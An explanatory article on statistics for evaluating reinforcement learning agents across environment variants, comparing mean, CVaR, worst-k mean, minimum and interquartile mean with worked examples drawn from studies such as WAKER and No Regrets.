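# Worst-case and average-case evaluation of reinforcement learning agents across environment variants

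## What is measured when an agent is tested across many environment variants?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot's surroundings. An agent that does well in one maze may get stuck in another, so researchers often test it in many versions of its environment, with different mazes, terrains or friction values. Such a test produces hundreds or thousands of scores, which must be reduced to one or two numbers per agent to fit in a results table. Average-case evaluation reports the mean of all the scores. Worst-case evaluation reports either the lowest score or the average of the lowest few. The two approaches can rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders, so deciding which ranking to trust requires knowing what each number measures.

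### A walking robot on generated terrain

In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023) tested a simulated walking robot on uneven ground. The robot is the Walker from the DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of simulated control tasks. At every time step it receives a 64 by 64 pixel image, applies forces at its joints and earns a reward, for instance for moving forward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, here a neural network. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the total reward the agent collects. Tanaka and Mahmood note in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that returns in the Control Suite lie between 0 and 1,000. Theoretical work often discounts later rewards, but the statistics below work the same way with or without discounting.

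A program generates the ground before each episode using Perlin noise, a standard technique for producing natural-looking random surfaces. The amplitude, between 0 and 1, sets the height of the bumps, and the length scale, between 0.2 and 2, sets how far apart they are. Each pair of values defines one environment variant, meaning one fixed setting of the environment's free parameters. Other papers call this a "level" or "environment instance". The test distribution is the probability distribution from which the tester draws variants. Rigter and colleagues drew both values uniformly from their ranges. They ran each policy in 100 variants and reported the average over all 100 runs and the average over the 10 worst.

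The choice of test distribution can affect a score as much as the agent does. In one test environment, a robot pushes coloured blocks into goal zones. The generator draws an arena size from 0 to 4, then a number of blocks from 0 up to that size, each uniformly. The score is the fraction of blocks that end in the right zone, and an arena without blocks counts as a full score of 1. The chance of drawing an empty arena is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5, or about 46%, so a robot that never moved would still get full marks in nearly half of its episodes, which makes a mean of 0.7 less impressive than it sounds. The average over the worst tenth of variants would normally include no empty arenas, but it also depends on which variants the generator produces and in what proportions.

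### Three sources of variation

If the robot earns a return of 820 in one test episode and 610 in another, the simplest explanation is that the variant changed. Steep, closely spaced bumps are harder to cross than gentle swells. Some variants may be so hard that no agent could do well on them, so some researchers prefer to measure regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the actual one.

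Returns can also vary because of chance within the episode. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) lists several sources: the environment can respond randomly to an action, the starting position can vary, and sensors, motors and the reward signal can add noise. Some policies also choose their actions partly at random. One policy in one variant therefore has a distribution of returns, which a finite number of runs (a couple of hundred is common) only approximates.

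Whether a difference between episodes belongs to the variant or to chance depends partly on what the tester treats as a parameter. Amplitude and length scale do not determine where each bump lies, so two episodes with the same pair of values can have different ground. If the tester stores the random number used to generate the surface and treats it as a third parameter, the layout of the bumps becomes part of the variant. The returns stay the same, but this changes which episodes count as repeats, meaning further runs of the same agent in the same variant.

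The two episodes may also come from two different agents. Training starts from random network weights and proceeds through random exploration, and a random number called the training seed determines both. Changing only the seed produces a different agent. Tanaka and Mahmood study this source of variation by itself, with 100 training runs per task for each algorithm in their main experiments.

A "worst 10%" can therefore be the worst tenth of several different collections. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) defines separate statistics for an algorithm's worst training runs and for the worst episodes of one fixed policy, and it recommends holding one factor constant when a tester needs to separate its effect from the others. Pooling episodes from different training runs makes the result harder to interpret. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized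 Actor-Critic* (2026) describes a test with 10 training seeds and 40 episodes per seed, and a statistic that averages the worst 10% of episode returns. If all 400 episodes are pooled, the worst 10% is 40 episodes. The same average could then come from 40 bad episodes scattered over ten agents, or from every episode of one agent whose training failed.

Some researchers rank variants instead of episodes. In *No Regrets* (2024), the agent plays 10 episodes on each of 10,000 random but solvable levels, and the tail consists of the levels with the lowest success rates. The two rankings give very different results when chance strongly affects the outcome of an episode. If an agent succeeds half the time on every level, its success rate on its worst tenth of levels is one half, but its worst tenth of episodes are all failures.

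The word "seed" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a training seed or an environment seed. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) test agents built on large language models on a data-retrieval task, where the seed determines the faults and duplicate records that the agent meets. Their worst case over seeds is therefore a worst case over environment variants for a fixed agent, not over training seeds.

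### The statistics and their formulas

When a fixed, trained agent runs one episode in a variant drawn at random from a fixed test distribution, its return *R* is a random variable. The mean and tenth percentile of *R*'s distribution are population quantities, which are fixed but cannot be observed directly. A test produces *n* returns, and a statistic computed from them is an estimate of the corresponding population quantity.

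This distinction also applies to error bars, which can show either the spread of the returns or the uncertainty about their mean. The spread depends on the agent and the test distribution, and more testing only makes the estimate of it more accurate. The uncertainty about the mean shrinks towards zero as episodes accumulate, so an agent can have a very narrow confidence interval around a mean of 700 and still often return 200. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same distinction for spread across training runs, and Tanaka and Mahmood call it a misuse to report uncertainty about a mean as if it were variation.

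The formulas are easiest to write with the *n* returns sorted from lowest to highest as $R_{(1)}, R_{(2)}, \dots, R_{(n)}$.

The **overall mean** is the average return over all test episodes, and it estimates the expected return:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}(R), \qquad \bar{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i .$$

The mean gives every episode the same weight, so losing ten points in a low-scoring episode lowers it as much as losing ten points in a high-scoring one.

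A **percentile** marks a position in the sorted list. At level α (0.1 for the tenth percentile) it is the lowest value such that at least a fraction α of returns are equal to it or below it. The usual estimate is the return at position αn, rounded down where αn is not a whole number:

$$q_\alpha = \min\{x : P(R \le x) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad \hat{q}_\alpha = R_{(\lfloor \alpha n \rfloor)} .$$

**Conditional value at risk**, or CVaR, comes from finance. At level α it is the expected return within the worst fraction α of the distribution. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that this equals the average of all the percentiles up to level α:

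$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u \, du .$$

Their term, expected shortfall, refers to the same quantity with its sign reversed, so a large number means a large loss. They also prove that expected shortfall is identical to the CVaR used in the finance literature.

The **worst-k mean** is the corresponding estimate. It is the average of the *k* lowest returns among the *n* test episodes:

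$$W_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_{(i)} .$$

The average of the *k* lowest values in a sample of *n* estimates CVaR at level α when k = αn. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, arrive at this formula from the natural way to average the worst cases in a sample, which is to sort the values and average the lowest ones. In their 2002 paper, they prove that, for independent draws, the result converges to the population value as *n* grows, provided *k* grows in proportion to *n*. If a tester keeps k = 10 while going from 100 episodes to 1,000, the estimate covers the worst hundredth of the distribution instead of the worst tenth.

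The **minimum return**, $R_{(1)}$, is the lowest return among the episodes that the tester ran. The population minimum is the lowest return that the agent can get anywhere under the test distribution. The sample minimum cannot be lower than the population minimum and is usually higher, by an amount that depends on *n*.

The worst-k mean, the average of an agent's *k* lowest returns, equals the minimum when k = 1 and the overall mean when k = n, the total number of returns. It can only rise or stay level as *k* grows, because each added return is at least as high as those already included. The minimum is therefore at most the worst-k mean, which is at most the overall mean. Zhang and colleagues report all three side by side. Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, train classifiers using the average of the *k* largest errors, which equals the maximum error when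 k = 1 and the ordinary average error when k = n.

### Two agents and one hundred episodes

Suppose two agents are each tested for 100 episodes. Agent A returns 100 in 90 episodes and 50 in the other 10. Agent B returns 95 in 99 episodes and 0 in the remaining one. A's mean return is (90 × 100 + 10 × 50)/100 = 95, and B's is (99 × 95 + 0)/100 = 94.05. The ten lowest returns average 50 for A and (0 + 9 × 95)/10 = 85.5 for B.

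| Statistic | Agent A | Agent B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean (k = 100) | 95 | 94.05 | A |
| Tenth percentile | 50 | 95 | B |
| Worst-10 mean | 50 | 85.5 | B |
| Minimum (k = 1) | 50 | 0 | A |

The means show how much return each agent earns per episode over a long series of similar episodes. A's mean is higher by 0.95. A's mean of 95 falls between its good score and its bad one, and none of its episodes returned that amount.

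The tenth percentile is the tenth-lowest return. B's would still be 95 if its one bad episode had returned 90, or minus 1,000, because a percentile doesn't depend on how low the returns below it are. Acerbi and Tasche explain that, for a portfolio, a percentile gives the smallest loss among the worst 10% of cases, while a tail average gives the expected loss in those cases. They find it strange that financial practice settled on the percentile.

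Percentiles can also be unstable. In A's list the tenth-lowest return is 50 and the eleventh-lowest is 100. If A's true distribution has exactly these proportions, then exactly a tenth of the returns are at or below any number from 50 up to just below 100. Any of these numbers could be called the tenth percentile, and by convention the lowest is used. The 2002 paper by Acerbi and Tasche shows that in such a case the estimate keeps switching between 50 and 100, however many episodes the tester adds. The average of the worst tenth, by contrast, settles at 50.

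The worst-10 mean is an agent's average return over the worst tenth of its episodes. A scored 50 in all ten of these episodes, so its mean equals its return in each one. B's mean of 85.5 averages one complete failure and nine episodes at B's normal level. An agent that scored 85.5 in all ten episodes would have the same worst-10 mean as B but no failures.

The minimum describes a single episode. B failed completely at least once, and A never fell below 50. The minimum does not measure how often an agent fails, so B's would be 0 whether it scored 0 in one episode or in ninety.

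The choice of k = 10 in the example is arbitrary, and the ranking of the agents depends on *k*. Up to k = 10, A's worst-k mean stays at 50, while B's is 95 − 95/k, which gives 47.5 for k = 2 and 63.3 for k = 3. Beyond k = 10, A's worst-k mean is 100 − 500/k, which equals B's at k = 81, where both are 93.8. A therefore ranks higher for k = 1 and 2, B for every *k* from 3 to 80, and A again from 82 to 100. A researcher who picked *k* after seeing the returns could make either agent rank higher.

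### Two meanings of α

Papers define α in two ways. Rigter and colleagues and Chan and colleagues use it for the worst fraction, the share of results that is averaged, as do *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) and Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACREL*. A lower α then means more caution, and α = 1 gives the overall mean. Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, use α for the fraction left out of the average. Their estimate divides by n(1 − α), a higher α means more caution, and α = 0 gives the overall mean.

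Both groups write CVaR as the expected return, given that the return is at or below the "value at risk" at level α, but they calculate the value at risk differently. This changes which agent ranks higher. If "CVaR at 0.1" refers to the worst 10% of episodes, A scores 50 and B scores 85.5. If it refers to the worst 90%, A scores 94.4 and B scores 93.9.

For quantities where high values are bad, such as response time, CVaR averages the highest values instead of the lowest. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages everything at or above a high percentile, so a lower result is better. Its example code labels the result with the number 95, meaning the worst 5%. Other papers write the worst fraction as a percentage, as *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* does with "CVaR-10%". If a paper's convention is unclear, the quickest check is to see which value of α gives the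 plain mean.

The conditional formula has a further weakness when many returns are equal. B's tenth percentile is 95, and all 100 of its returns are at or below 95, so the average of "all returns at or below the tenth percentile" is 94.05, the overall mean. The general formula in Acerbi and Tasche's 2001 paper, here with the sign changed to suit returns, subtracts the surplus:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big(R\,\mathbf{1}_{\{R \le q_\alpha\}}\big) - q_\alpha\big(P(R \le q_\alpha) - \alpha\big)\Big).$$

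The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. For B this gives (94.05 − 95 × 0.9)/0.1 = 85.5, which matches the table. The estimate that Singh and colleagues print has a more obvious error, because it sums every return at or below the threshold but divides by the intended number of episodes. For B's worst tenth, this gives 9,405/10 = 940.5, almost ten times the best return B achieved.

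This problem doesn't arise when returns vary continuously, because exact ties then have probability zero. Godbout and colleagues state their definition only for that case. But ties are common when the score is either success or failure, or when many episodes reach the same maximum. Averaging exactly the *k* lowest returns gives the right figure whether or not there are ties.

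## Which failures does the average hide, and when do tail statistics miss something too?

The mean and the worst-10 mean can also lead to different conclusions about real agents. Rigter and colleagues reported both statistics for policies trained by several methods on 14 simulated robot tasks. In some results, the worst-10 mean shows a difference that is easy to miss in the mean. In others, the two statistics rank the methods in opposite orders, and in one, the worst-10 mean is zero for every method.

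### How WAKER chooses its training variants

The study introduces WAKER (Weighted Acquisition of Knowledge across Environments for Robustness), a method for training a world model, which is a neural network that predicts how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. The agent first explores without any reward. The researchers then pick a task, such as walking or hopping, and train a policy for it entirely on the model's predictions, with no further data from the environment.

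Such a policy is likely to fail where the predictions are wrong. Under idealised assumptions, Rigter and colleagues prove that for any task the policy's regret in variant θ is limited by the model's error there:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\theta) \le \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,E(\theta).$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. E(θ) is the model's expected prediction error, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent explores in the way that exposes the most error. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, no return can exceed 100, but the bound is below 100 only when E(θ) is under about 0.0025. Its practical use is in guiding the agent to collect more data in the variants where the model is least accurate.

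WAKER estimates this error from the disagreement among ten networks that predict the same next step. In 20% of exploration episodes, it draws a variant at random. In the rest, it chooses among variants it has already visited, favouring either those with the largest estimated error (WAKER-M) or those where the error is falling fastest (WAKER-R). The main baseline is domain randomisation, which draws all its training variants at random from the test distribution. WAKER and domain randomisation are each tested with Plan2Explore, which seeks situations the model predicts poorly, and with random actions. The other methods in the study use only Plan2Explore.

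The final policies are all trained to maximise expected reward, so WAKER can improve the tail only indirectly, through the data it collects. Rigter and colleagues wanted to measure regret, but this requires the best achievable return in each variant, which they did not know, so they used the worst-10 mean instead.

### A small gap in the mean and a large one in the tail

The first two rows of the table give results for the "sort" task in Clean Up, the block-pushing environment, where the agent must push each block into the zone of its own colour. The other rows come from the same study and show different patterns. "Re-weighting" is a hand-made training schedule that concentrates on steep ground. All figures are averages over five training seeds.

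| Task | Explorer | Training method | Overall mean | Worst-10 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, sort | Plan2Explore | WAKER-M | 0.973 | 0.711 |
| Clean Up, sort | Plan2Explore | Domain randomisation | 0.929 | 0.397 |
| Terrain Hopper, hop | Plan2Explore | Re-weighting | 456.5 | 345.5 |
| Terrain Hopper, hop | Plan2Explore | Domain randomisation | 491.8 | 278.7 |
| Clean Up, sort-reverse | Random actions | WAKER-M | 0.771 | 0.000 |
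| Clean Up, sort-reverse | Random actions | Domain randomisation | 0.739 | 0.000 |

In the sort task, the gap between the methods is 0.044 on the mean and 0.314 on the worst-10 mean, about seven times as large, because both methods lost most of their points in their ten worst runs. The maximum score is 1, so over 100 runs domain randomisation lost 100 × (1 − 0.929) = 7.1 points, of which 10 × (1 − 0.397) = 6.0 came from its ten worst runs. WAKER-M lost 2.7 points, essentially all of them in its ten worst runs. (The same calculation gives 2.9 lost points for those ten runs, slightly more than the total, so the two published figures probably come from separate sets of test runs.) Both methods scored close to 1 in the other 90 runs, helped by the many arenas without blocks.

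The mean does register the failures, but it dilutes them. If U is the average return outside the worst fraction α, the gap in the mean between two agents is

$$\Delta\mu = \alpha\,\Delta\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta U .$$

With α = 0.1, the tail gap of 0.314 contributes only 0.031 to the gap in the mean. The difference is still noticeable when measured from full marks, since domain randomisation lost 2.6 times as many points as WAKER-M.

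The mean does not show how an agent's losses are distributed across runs. Seven complete failures in 100 runs give a mean of 0.93, and so do 14 runs that each leave half the blocks in the wrong place. The mean of the 10 worst runs is 0.3 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

A larger gap between two methods is not necessarily clearer evidence that one is better, because scores may also vary more across training seeds. With five seeds, the standard deviation on the worst-10 mean was 0.09 for WAKER-M and 0.12 for domain randomisation, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 on the overall mean. The gap is larger on the worst-10 mean, but the methods are roughly three standard deviations apart on either statistic, so the worst-10 mean does not separate them much more reliably.

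### When training on hard variants lowers the mean

Terrain Hopper puts a one-legged robot on the same kind of generated ground as the Walker. The re-weighting schedule uses random variants for 20% of exploration. The other 80% uses variants with the steepest and most closely spaced bumps (amplitudes from 0.8 to 1 and length scales from 0.2 to 0.4), which make up only about 2% of the test distribution.

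On the hop task, this schedule beats domain randomisation by 67 points on the worst-10 mean but loses by 35 points on the overall mean. If both figures describe the same runs, the other 90 runs averaged about 469 with re-weighting and 515 with domain randomisation, so the robot did better on its worst ground but worse on average elsewhere. Neither mean shows this trade-off on its own. The ranking of the two methods also reverses between the two means for hopping backwards and for the Walker's walking and running tasks.

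On the hop task, WAKER-M's worst-10 mean of 342.0 comes close to the re-weighted schedule's, and its overall mean falls much less, to 483.8. Across all 14 tasks with Plan2Explore, it has a higher worst-10 mean than domain randomisation in 13 and a higher overall mean in nine. Rigter and colleagues conclude that WAKER improves robustness without reducing average performance. That is fair for the tasks taken together, but the five tasks with a lower overall mean are all on generated terrain. WAKER-M still has the higher worst-10 mean in four of them, but in the fifth, where the Hopper only has to stand, its worst-10 mean is lower too.

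Training only on the hardest variant usually lowers both the mean and the worst-10 mean. In a version of Clean Up with a car-like robot, one set of agents trained only in the largest arena, with two blocks of each colour. On the sort task these agents had a mean of 0.816 and a worst-10 mean of 0.041, against 0.967 and 0.665 for domain randomisation. An agent's ten worst runs need not be in the ten hardest arenas, because an agent trained only in the hardest arena may fail in one that other agents find easy. On the Walker's "flip" task, however, training only on the steepest ground gave the best result on both statistics.

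### When every agent has a tail score of zero

The last two rows of the table come from a task in which each block belongs in the zone of the opposite colour and the agent explores by taking random actions. The worst-10 mean is 0.000 for WAKER-M, WAKER-R and domain randomisation, so every policy left all the blocks in the wrong place in at least ten of its 100 runs. The worst-10 mean would be the same whether that happened in 11 runs or in 50, so it cannot rank the methods.

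The overall means are 0.771 for WAKER-M, 0.758 for WAKER-R and 0.739 for domain randomisation. If 46% of the arenas were empty, the averages in arenas with blocks were about 0.58 for WAKER-M and 0.52 for domain randomisation. The mean can still rank these policies, although the gaps are no larger than the variation between training seeds.

These means come from an earlier version of the paper. The later version lists 0.891 for WAKER-M and 0.958 for WAKER-R, which looks like a copying error because both numbers, with their standard deviations, also appear in the table's next row under two other methods. A mean of 0.958 is impossible here, since an agent that scores 0 in ten of 100 runs cannot average more than 0.9.

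A finer score can reveal differences between agents whose tail scores are all at or near the minimum. The earlier version also reports the total reward, which includes small rewards for moving a block towards its zone. The worst-10 means for total reward are 4.8 for WAKER-M, 1.8 for WAKER-R and −11.0 for domain randomisation. But the standard deviations across seeds are between 17 and 21, so even this score does not establish a ranking.

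The problem is most severe when each episode simply succeeds or fails. If the success rate is μ, and success scores 1 and failure 0, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{1-\mu}{\alpha}\right).$$

When episodes are scored as pass or fail, the worst fraction α of them includes every failure, unless failures exceed α, in which case it consists entirely of failures. The tail score is the success rate within that fraction. At α = 0.1, overall success rates of 98% and 95% give tail scores of 0.8 and 0.5, and any rate of 90% or less gives 0. Because the tail score depends only on the overall success rate, it can magnify differences between good agents and erase those between poor ones, but it can never reverse a ranking based on the mean. To learn anything new from the tail, a tester has to group the episodes, for example by variant.

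### Ten thousand solvable levels

*No Regrets* groups its results this way. It compares methods for choosing training levels, mostly in two navigation environments. In Minigrid, the agent crosses a small grid maze and sees only the squares in front of it. In JaxNav, a wheeled robot steers around walls using distance readings from a laser scanner.

The proposed method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), tries the current agent on thousands of random levels and trains it on those it solves sometimes but not always. SFL ranks each level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on that level. This score peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Alternatives include domain randomisation; Prioritised Level Replay, which stores and repeats levels with high estimated regret; and ACCEL, which also makes small changes to such levels. The regret estimates were poor. The levels that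 Prioritised Level Replay and ACCEL stored had average success rates between 84% and 97%, so the agents were mostly practising what they could already do. The levels that SFL selected had an average success rate of 59%.

The researchers run the agent for ten episodes on each of the 10,000 solvable test levels, then run it again on the α% of levels where it did worst. They use new runs because the runs that selected these levels would understate the agent's success rate on them. The average success rate in the new runs is the result for that α. Repeating this for many values of α gives a curve that reaches the overall success rate at α = 100%.

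In single-agent JaxNav, the methods perform similarly at α = 100%, but SFL is ahead over a wide range of smaller values. All the methods solve the great majority of levels, so the levels where they differ have little effect on the overall rate. In Minigrid, most methods also perform similarly on a set of hand-designed mazes, the usual test in this field, but SFL is clearly ahead on the worst random levels.

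Reporting a curve instead of a single tail statistic prevents researchers from choosing a favourable *k* after seeing the results. It also shows where the tail score reaches zero. Among the unfiltered random levels that SFL tried during training, the median success rate was 99% but the mean was only 69%, and very few levels had intermediate rates. Roughly three in ten must therefore have had success rates near zero. Every method would probably score zero on the worst tenth of such a collection, which is why the filter for solvable levels matters.

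Tail scores also depend on how hard the test distribution is. With 30 walls in Minigrid instead of 60, all the methods performed about equally well, even on their worst levels. In JaxNav, where steering is difficult even with few obstacles, SFL kept its lead after a similar change. The worst tenth of an easy test may contain nothing difficult, so similar tail scores on it do not show that two agents are equally robust.

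Neither the mean nor the curve shows which levels an agent fails. Suppose two agents each fail every time on 100 of the 10,000 levels and succeed every time on the rest. Their curves are identical whether they fail on the same 100 levels or on entirely different ones. If the levels are the same, the agents may share a weakness. If they are different, each agent can solve the levels the other fails, so better training might fix those failures.

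*No Regrets* addresses this with heatmaps that compare two methods level by level. Each cell counts the levels that one method solves x% of the time and the other y% of the time. Levels that both always solve fall in the top right corner, which is the brightest part of each map for JaxNav. Levels that one method solves more often lie on its side of the diagonal. More lie on SFL's side, but the other method does better on some levels, which neither curve would show.

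The heatmaps lose some information too, because each success rate is an average over training seeds. With ten seeds, a rate of 90% can mean that every agent fails one time in ten, or that nine agents always succeed and one always fails.

### Why the interquartile mean leaves out failures

Some advice on reporting reinforcement learning results recommends discarding the lowest scores. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, propose the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. For *n* sorted scores, with *n* divisible by four, it is

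$$\mathrm{IQM} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=n/4+1}^{3n/4} x_{(i)} .$$

The interquartile mean can hide frequent failures when it is applied to one agent's episodes. Suppose an agent returns 0 in 24 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other 76. Its mean is 76 and its worst-10 mean is 0, but its interquartile mean is 100. For agents A and B from the earlier example, the interquartile means are 100 and 95, the same as they would be if neither agent had any bad episodes.

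Agarwal and colleagues instead compare training algorithms on large collections of tasks, such as Atari games, where each score describes a whole training run on one game. They rescale the scores so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches an average human. A few games can then dominate the mean. Two of the algorithms they examine score above 50 on James Bond. In a collection of 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds about 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as playing at human level on all 55.

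The median avoids this problem, but an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing the median. The median also varies a lot when there are few training runs. Researchers usually do only a few because five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days of GPU time.

To measure the effect of having few runs, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games and repeatedly drew smaller sets from these runs. Using the median, they needed about 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement reliably, and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement. They needed far fewer with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores. Dropping them is sensible when the budget allows only a handful of runs and the goal is to find which algorithm usually does better, because an extreme score may be an accident of one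 training seed or a quirk of one game. A test of robustness across variants, however, is meant to find the low scores.

The same paper offers two tools that keep the low scores. The first is the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. Scores above the target count as meeting it exactly, so high scores on some games cannot make up for low scores on others. On Atari, some algorithms that rank better by median or interquartile mean rank worse by optimality gap. Agarwal and colleagues infer that recent algorithms have improved on average but seem to do worse on the games where they are below human level.

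Like the choice of *k*, the choice of target can change which agent ranks better. With a target return of 90, agent A has a gap of 4 and agent B a gap of 0.9, so B is better. With a target of 50, A has no gap and B has a gap of 0.5, so A is better. The target therefore needs to come from the task, for instance the lowest return acceptable in use.

The second tool is the performance profile, a curve that shows what fraction of the scores lie above each threshold τ. For the *n* returns of one agent it is

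$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}_{\{R_i > \tau\}} .$$

At a threshold of 40, the profile is 100% for A and 99% for B. At 60 it is 90% for A and 99% for B, and at 97 it is 90% for A and 0% for B. The curves cross twice, so neither agent is better at every threshold. If one agent's profile were never below the other's, its mean, every percentile and every worst-k mean would be at least as good. Agarwal and colleagues find that this rarely happens on large benchmarks. When returns cannot be negative, the area under the profile equals the mean.

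A profile of episode returns contains all the information in the sorted list, so a reader can calculate any of the other statistics from it. Like the curves in *No Regrets*, it does not show which variants produced the low returns. One bad episode in 100 also moves the curve by only one percentage point, which is hard to see in a printed figure.

### Averages reported as robustness

Methods that train against the worst case do not always report a worst-case result. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to maximise its return against the most damaging adversary, a second agent that learns to disturb the first and reduce its return. However, the paper's "robustness evaluation curves" plot the average return across varying properties of the environment, with a band for the 95% confidence interval across five training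 seeds.

This average measures one form of robustness, because an agent that works only under its training conditions will have a low average over a range of conditions. But an agent that returns 900 in 90 settings and 0 in the other ten has the same average, 810, as an agent that returns 810 in every setting. Their worst-10 means are 0 and 810, respectively. The confidence band doesn't distinguish the two agents, because it shows uncertainty across training seeds. If all five training runs produced agents that failed in the same ten settings, the band could be very narrow.

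Even the training objective is only partly worst-case. The adversary searches for the strategy that most reduces the agent's expected return, which averages over chance events within the episode. A strategy that causes a rare disaster may therefore reduce expected return less than one that causes a small loss every time.

The same group's later method, RACER, moves further from a pure worst case. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that an unrestricted adversary keeps knocking the robot over, and the robot learns little from lying on the ground. RACER therefore penalizes the adversary when the robot is already in a risky state, for example when its torso is low. On a running task, easing the attack in risky states gave higher returns and less variation than strengthening it or ignoring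 risk. This variation is again between five training seeds, so it does not show how returns differ between environment variants.

Other recent work reports the mean and the tail together, as Zhang and colleagues do for their language-model agents. The mean, the worst-k mean and the minimum are all computed from the same returns, so reporting the tail requires no extra test episodes, although the number of episodes affects how accurate each statistic is.

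## How does the number of test episodes change each statistic?

If a tester runs the same agent for 1,000 episodes instead of 100, the overall mean will probably change little and become more precise. The minimum return will probably fall. The average of the ten lowest returns will fall too, but the average of the lowest tenth of returns will barely move.

The formulas below apply to *n* independent episodes of one trained agent, with a new variant drawn at random for each episode. They need adjusting when a tester runs several episodes per variant or pools agents from several training seeds, because returns from the same variant or agent tend to be similar.

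### The mean and the minimum

The expected value of the sample mean is μ, whatever the number of episodes. Its standard error, which is the typical distance between the sample mean and μ, is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar{R}) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the returns. Halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes.

A hundred episodes can be too few to compare two means. Suppose the proportions in the earlier example are the true probabilities, so agent A returns 100 with probability 90% and 50 otherwise, and agent B returns 95 with probability 99% and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation is 15 for A and about 9.5 for B. After 100 episodes each, the difference between the sample means has a standard error of about 1.8, nearly twice the true difference of 0.95. The tester would need about 1,400 episodes per agent for the true difference to equal two standard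 errors.

The minimum has no fixed expected value. Each extra episode either lowers it or leaves it where it was. If F(x) is the probability that a return is at or below *x*, the minimum stays above *x* only if all *n* returns do:

$$P(R_{(1)} > x) = (1-F(x))^n .$$

For returns with a standard normal distribution, the expected minimum is about −1.54 at n = 10, −2.51 at n = 100 and −3.24 at n = 1,000. The table rescales these values for an agent whose returns are roughly normal with a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 100, and adds two versions of the worst-k mean.

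| Expected value | 10 episodes | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Mean of the lowest tenth | 546 | 527 | 525 |
| Mean of the 10 lowest | 700 | 527 | 435 |
| Minimum | 546 | 449 | 376 |

Comparing minimums from tests of different lengths can therefore make the worse agent look better. A second agent with a mean of 600 and the same spread would have an expected minimum of 446 after 10 episodes, which is 70 points higher than the better agent's expected minimum after 1,000 episodes.

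Running more episodes also does little to steady the minimum. Between 10 and 100 episodes, the standard error of this agent's mean drops from 32 to 10, but the standard deviation of its minimum drops only from about 59 to 43.

With independent episodes and a continuous distribution of returns, the chance that the next episode sets a new minimum after n episodes is 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 episodes is equally likely to have the lowest return. On average, this is the share of the distribution that lies below the observed minimum. After 100 episodes, about 1% of future returns will be lower than that minimum. How much lower depends on the shape of the tail, which the tester cannot infer from the minimum.

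The minimum of a random sample is also an awkward measure of the worst case, because it depends on how likely each variant is. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) distinguishes robust methods, which prepare for the worst scenario in a set regardless of its likelihood, from risk-sensitive methods, which consider likelihood. A robust measure would likewise ignore likelihood, but a random sample seldom includes improbable variants. If there are only 20 possible friction values, the tester can avoid this problem by running all 20.

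### The chance of missing a rare failure

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* in each episode. It gets through one episode without failing with probability 1 − p, and through *n* independent episodes with probability

$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ episodes}) = (1-p)^n .$$

Agent B has a failure rate of p = 1%, so a test of n = 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no failures. In that case, B's minimum would be 95 instead of 0. Agent A would almost certainly still have at least one bad episode, so its minimum would be 50. B would then rank above A by minimum, the reverse of the earlier example.

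If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this must be at most 0.05, which takes 299 episodes when p = 1%. Rigter and colleagues ran 100 episodes for each policy, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in about 3% of episodes. Singh and colleagues evaluated their walking robots over 1,000 episodes, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in about 0.3% of episodes.

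The same equation also works backwards. If a tester has seen no failures in *n* episodes, the largest failure probability that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

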